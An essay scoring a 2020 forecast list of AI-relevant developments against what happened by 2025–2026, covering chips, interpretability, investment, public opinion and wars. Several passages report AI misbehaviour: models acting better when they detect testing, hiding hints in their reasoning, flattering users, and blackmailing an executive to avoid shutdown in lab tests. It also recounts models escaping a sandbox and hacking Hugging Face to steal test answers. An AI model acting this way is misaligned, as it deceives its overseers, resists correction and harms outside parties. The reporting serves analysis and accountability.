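A theorem prover is a program that finds or checks mathematical proofs. The new systems use AI to write proofs in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. In July 2025 one such system, Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That score meets the gold-medal standard.

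Kokotajlo listed provers because they might help with alignment research that involves proofs. There is little sign so far that they have. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that proving an AI system safe would require a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a way to verify that the system produces only those outcomes. A better prover helps with verification, but nobody knows how to write "don't harm people" precisely enough to prove anything useful about a language model, and that seems to be harder than verification.

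### Interpretability (13)

Interpretability improved a great deal after 2020. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how signals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku led to particular answers. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, signals for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", became active before it started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" signal, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is fairly strong evidence that the model planned the line, because changing the signal changed the whole line.

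Developers also use these tools to check models before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes internal signals linked to the model's awareness of being tested. Suppressing them made the model misbehave more often in some tests, so at least some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. An auditor looking only at the model's answers could easily have missed this.

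The limits are serious, though. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The reasoning that many models write out before answering is easier to read, but it isn't reliable either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Researchers can now see fragments of a model's thinking and planning, but they can't confirm its goals, which the entry also required.

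### Research tools (1)

Item 1 requires only that research tools speed up progress in some field, and AlphaFold 2 did this within months of the list. The system, built by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. By 2022 the company had published more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Research tools had a smaller effect on AI development. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve algorithms, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%.

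By 2026 researchers were testing whether AI could direct AI research in addition to assisting with it. *TasteVal* (2026) compared models with human experts at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in coding skill shouldn't matter much. The agent wasn't told whether a human or a model had designed each experiment.

### Weak, expensive and slow AGI (33–35)

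Weak AGI would do everything humans do, but less well than a skilled human. Some people think it arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that language models count because they can deal with almost any topic and with tasks their developers never planned for. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was general-purpose but very limited by later standards.

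But Kokotajlo's definition also requires learning, which was a major weakness in 2025. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scored models on ten broad mental abilities, and GPT-5 got 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. It also couldn't cook a meal or repair a pipe, and "all the tasks humans do" is hard to read as excluding physical tasks. You could still reasonably ignore them, since a paralysed person can be extremely intelligent.

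The word "weak" also describes real systems poorly. Kokotajlo imagined a system that was mediocre at everything, but real ones are better than most experts at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy.

Expensive AGI would be more intelligent than any human but cost vastly more to run. Slow AGI would match the smartest humans but take much longer to train and learn than the AI systems of 2020. Both would have to be true AGI, so they did not arrive either.

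### Chip manufacturing (4)

Kokotajlo suggested that chip-making might continue to consolidate, allowing one country or a small group to restrict AI research. Both happened. The Taiwanese company TSMC had just over half of the world's contract chip-making revenue in 2020 and about 70% in 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

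In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions on equipment in 2023. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a lack of money.

The controls slowed Chinese developers but didn't stop them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could sell legally, smugglers brought in restricted ones, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as the best American ones. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much more powerful chip, to China in return for 25% of the revenue. A few countries can clearly restrict the hardware, but they don't always want to.

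### Brains and human enhancement (18, 19, 29–32)

Scientists mapped the roughly 140,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly in 2024, but a human brain has about 86 billion. Implants turned paralysed people's attempted speech into text, and neurons in a dish learned to play Pong. Companies also began selling embryo screening for predicted intelligence. None of this has mattered much for AI. The implants restore lost abilities and don't make healthy researchers faster, and a child born from a selected embryo in 2025 won't be doing research until the 2040s. Item 18 would partly count as having happened under the AI Impacts wording, which includes tutoring software, because many students now learn with chatbots.

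### One technology behind many items

Kokotajlo listed prediction, persuasion, theorem proving and language processing as separate tools. General language models supplied much of all four and also became research assistants. Exceptions include AlphaFold, a specialised system, and the concentration of chip-making, which began long before chatbots.

Suppose someone using the random button had given items 9 to 12 a probability of 0.2 each. Independent draws would produce all four in only 0.16% of futures (0.2^4), but if a single invention brings all of them, the true figure could be as high as 20%. Several hits on the list may also reflect one development, in which case they aren't separate evidence that Kokotajlo chose well.

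A commenter in 2020 pointed out that the list omitted progress in algorithms, which might let developers train a model like GPT-3 with, say, a thousandth of the computing power. Kokotajlo replied that he had considered "New insights accelerate AI development" but left it out because it was too closely tied to AI timelines. He agreed it belonged on the list and wrote "Will add", but the archived copies have no such item.

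It would easily have counted as a hit. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, the requirement fell about 300-fold between June 2020 and December 2025, while chip performance per dollar grew only about sixfold.

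## Which of the listed events and shifts in attitudes and power happened?

The other 19 items are events, changes in attitude and shifts of power.

| Item | Verdict, end of 2025 | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| New and powerful forms of addiction (17) | Did not happen | Average time on social media hardly changed |
| Landscape of effective strategies for influencing AI development changes substantially (20) | Happened | Election spending and legislation became major routes |
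| Global economic collapse (21) | Did not happen | World output fell about 3% in 2020, then recovered |
| Scientific stagnation (22) | Did not happen | AI research sped up |
| Global catastrophe (23) | Happened in part | COVID-19 killed millions but didn't slow AI |
| Shift in level of public attention on AGI (24) | Happened | Public concern jumped after ChatGPT, and governments held summits |
| Change in investment in AGI development (25) | Happened | Four companies' capital spending more than quadrupled |
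| New social movements or ideological shifts (26) | Happened in part | Movements formed but stayed small |
| Harbinger of AGI (27) | Happened | Experts and forecasters moved their dates much closer |
| AI alignment warning shot (28) | Happened in part | Real failures were mild until July 2026 |
| Major leak of AI research (37) | Happened in part | Meta's LLaMA weights spread, but no trove of secrets did |
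| Broader or more sophisticated surveillance (40) | Happened in part | Face recognition grew, but nobody used surveillance to police AI development |
| Autonomous weapons (41) | Happened in part | Drones in Ukraine steer themselves for the last part of an attack |
| Shift in importance of governments, corporations, and other groups (42) | Happened | Governments began regulating the most capable models |
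| Catastrophe in strategically important location (43) | Did not happen | Earthquakes stopped Taiwan's chip plants only briefly |
| Change in national AI research loci (44) | Did not happen | No third country rivalled the United States and China |
| Large war (45) | Happened in part | Russia invaded Ukraine, with little effect on leading AI companies |
| Civil war or regime change in major relevant countries (46) | Did not happen | South Korea's attempted martial law lasted hours |
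| Formation of a world government (47) | Did not happen | The UN's new AI bodies can only advise |

### Public attention and investment (24 and 25)

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question about AI since 2021, when 37% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) reports 38% for 2022 and 52% for August 2023. America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise* dates the 2022 survey to December, only weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so nearly all of the increase came in about the first eight months that the public could use a capable chatbot. Opinion has barely moved since. Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports 50% for June 2025, and Pew found 52% again in June 2026.

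People who told these polls they were worried about AI may have been thinking of jobs or fake videos rather than AGI. Government actions are better evidence. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

Investment changed even more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $94.2 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi, and over $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. They expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The 2020 figure comes from a weak source, but it fits S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), which put the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at six times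 their 2020 spending. That implies the three spent about $82 billion in 2020.

The growth in this spending is hard to explain without AI, though some of the money has nothing to do with it. Amazon's 2025 total includes almost $40 billion for its retail business, and the data centres also run ordinary websites and company software. The companies are running short of cash to pay for the growth. Fitzgerald calculated that their combined free cash flow, the money left after this spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion.

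Kokotajlo's example of a rush was major nations starting megaprojects to build AGI, and none had done so by the end of 2025. The nearest thing was probably Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. President Trump announced it in January 2025, but companies and investors were to provide the money. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, but Congress did not fund one. The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, has national laboratories build AI for scientific research.

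### Signs that AGI is near (27)

Item 27 requires evidence that convinces "at least a relevant minority of people" that advanced AGI is near. The best-known repeated survey of AI researchers shows a large shift around ChatGPT's launch. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

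The dates themselves deserve little trust. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every human *occupation*, and the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every task. Machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job, so the wording of the question must greatly affect the answers. The shift toward earlier dates is more informative, because the researchers compared answers to the same question. The date for occupations also moved 48 years earlier.

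Forecasters changed their minds more. According to 80,000 Hours, the average estimate of the time until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 50 years to five in the four years to early 2025. Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than Kokotajlo's in some respects. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped create modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks, and said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away.

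More safety work followed. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, including policy, in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Shorter timelines were plausibly one cause, though AI companies were hiring for almost every kind of role in those years.

### Alignment warning shots (28)

A warning shot has to happen in the real world, so laboratory tests don't count. By the end of 2025, two products had failed in ways that qualify as warning shots.

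In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife and threatened other users. In response, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. The episode made many people uneasy about chatbots, but it was easy to laugh at, and GPT-4's abilities did more to prompt the surge in policy work later that year.

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 is a clearer example of a technical alignment problem. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, and people tend to reward flattery. OpenAI promised to test for this before future releases, which is additional safety work but a narrow fix by one company.

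The most alarming results came from laboratory tests. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes tests in which models controlled a fictional company's email, and the messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Safety researchers took this seriously, but critics could reasonably object that the scenario was designed to leave few other options. In a version where the model had to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% when it concluded that it was being tested.

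So item 28 had happened only in part by the end of 2025. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's staff didn't know about the break-in for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

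Some people questioned whether this was an alignment failure, arguing that it isn't surprising for a model to hack when its safeguards are off and it has been told to. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay and colleagues that stories about dangerous models also help OpenAI raise money, because investors take the danger as a sign that the models are powerful. An article in Lawfare says that the breach was real and unplanned, but that OpenAI turned it into marketing.

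These objections don't explain the choice of target. OpenAI wanted its models to carry out attacks inside a test, not to attack another company or cheat. This is a fairly clear case of AI pursuing something other than what people intended, and it had a real victim. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person, but still counts three major escapes of this kind.

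The hack convinced people outside the AI safety movement. Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, cited warnings about existential risk (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, and that the interesting question is why people reacted to this one. They may have reacted partly because it hurt an outside company.

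Some safety work followed quickly. According to Platformer, OpenAI gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety groups, access to information about the attack, and they published a 91-page report. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). But the commercial race continued. A week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for a quick release of the model involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

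### Movements and ways of influencing AI (20 and 26)

People did form movements about AI, as Kokotajlo suggested, but their protests were small. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, held one of its largest protests outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and about 60 people came. But in late 2025, over 100,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe.

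Campaigns for AI welfare were smaller still. Three humans and seven chatbots led the United Foundation of AI Rights when the *Guardian* wrote about it in August 2025. The idea had more influence inside Anthropic, which in 2024 hired a researcher to work on model welfare and later let some Claude models end abusive conversations.

The people who build AI changed their views too. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, 1,178 AI workers, including two of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter about AI that can develop better AI by itself. According to a Chinese report, 张's *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of AI development, so that slowing down would be possible if it became necessary. They thought competition would stop any company or country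 from slowing down alone. Their request was more cautious than the call to slow down described in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026).

The change in effective strategies (item 20) is easier to see. In 2020 Kokotajlo's example of an unusual but effective strategy was Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which had brought many people into AI safety. By 2025 much more conventional methods were available:

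- **Election spending.** Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives. Two former members of Congress set up a rival group and hoped to raise $50 million.
- **Legislation.** California's governor vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a weaker one in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. State legislatures adopted about 100 AI measures that year.
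- **Lawsuits.** Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books. Parents sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

Kokotajlo expected that as more people tried to influence AI, ordinary strategies would improve and clever, unusual ones would lose their advantage. The first part looks right, but the second is doubtful, partly because Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a piece of speculative fiction that Kokotajlo co-wrote and published on a website.

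### Governments, research centres, surveillance and weapons (40, 41, 42 and 44)

Power over AI has clearly shifted toward governments since 2020, when they had few rules for advanced AI. The European Union has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, wherever the developers are based. The United States went further in June 2026, when Trump signed an order creating a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, as Ortutay and colleagues reported. No government nationalised an AI company, which was Kokotajlo's example of such a shift, and companies still made most of the important decisions.

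No new national centre of AI research emerged to rival the United States and China. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Washington could now also use chip exports to reward allies, but hosting computers doesn't necessarily make a country a centre of research. Policymakers could still treat international coordination mainly as a problem between the United States and China.

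Surveillance became broader. Clearview AI, an American company that identifies people by comparing their faces with photos from the internet, had about three billion images in 2020 and more than 30 billion by 2024, when the Dutch privacy regulator fined it €30.5 million. The EU has since banned the untargeted collection of online photos for such databases. Kokotajlo was more interested in whether surveillance could help to police technology. In 2025, American lawmakers proposed a bill that would do something like this by requiring exported AI chips to report their location, but it had not become law by the end of the year.

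Ukraine and Russia both used drones that can follow a target by themselves after a human has chosen it, which helps because jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. These weapons are only partly autonomous, and most drones still had human pilots. The effect on policy has been weak. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia voting against, but there is no treaty.

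### Wars, disasters and leaks (21, 23, 37, 43, 45 and 46)

COVID-19 was a global catastrophe. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. But it didn't slow AI research, probably because people can do most of it from home. AlphaFold 2, for example, appeared in the pandemic's first year. The economy didn't collapse either. World output shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021.

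The pandemic may have affected AI more through chips. Demand for electronics surged, chipmakers couldn't keep up, and carmakers had to stop production lines. The shortage helped persuade Congress to approve $52.7 billion for the American chip industry in 2022, though competition with China was at least as important.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the largest war in Europe since 1945. The war accelerated work on military drones, as Kokotajlo's entry would suggest, but there is little sign that it drew leading AI companies away from safety research. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and a year later Google abandoned its promise not to build AI for weapons. Rivalry with China seems a more likely reason for these changes than the war in Ukraine. The war also halted production at two Ukrainian firms that supplied about half the world's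 chip-grade neon, a gas used in printing circuits, but chipmakers had stocks and found other suppliers.

No strategically important chip plant or technology centre was destroyed. Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years struck in April 2024, but TSMC had most of its machines running again within a day. In March 2026 drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks showed that data centres can become military targets, but they don't count here because the sites weren't home to a leading AI project.

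The closest thing to regime change in a major AI country was in South Korea, which makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, parliament overturned it within hours, and he later lost office by constitutional means. An ordinary US election had more effect on AI policy, because Trump cancelled his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office.

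In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Hobbyists soon had the smaller versions running on laptops. The leak made AI development more open and harder to control, as Kokotajlo had expected a leak to do. But he had in mind something like Edward Snowden's release of secret American intelligence files, whereas Meta had already published a paper explaining how it built LLaMA. The long-term effect is also uncertain, because Meta released the next version openly in July 2023 and might have done so without the leak.

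### Addiction, stagnation and world government (17, 22 and 47)

Kokotajlo wrote that the average person spent 144 minutes a day on social media and that the trend was clearly upward. That trend was already doubtful, because Buchholz (2020), in *These are the countries that spend the most and least time*, reported that use had levelled off by early 2020. The average rose only slightly, to 147 minutes in 2022, according to the World Economic Forum's *Which countries spend the most time on social media?* (2022). The closest recent figure is 141 minutes in 2025, from MBE Magazine's *Daily Social Media Use Now Reaches 2+ Hours a Day*.

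The answer depends on what counts as social media and on which age group is measured. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* puts average use at 18 hours and 36 minutes a week, or about 159 minutes a day, when it includes video services such as YouTube and TikTok. According to S&P Global (2025), American adults as a whole spent less time on social media in 2025 than in 2023, but those in Generation Z, born from the late 1990s, increased their use from 4.5 to 5.1 hours a day.

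Chatbots may be a newer form of addiction. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. This is serious for those people, but the problem is far too small to cause the economic and scientific slowdown Kokotajlo described.

Scientific stagnation did not slow AI research, although a 2023 study in *Nature* found that papers and patents in general had become less likely to push their fields in new directions. There is no world government. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI in August 2025, but neither has power over any country.
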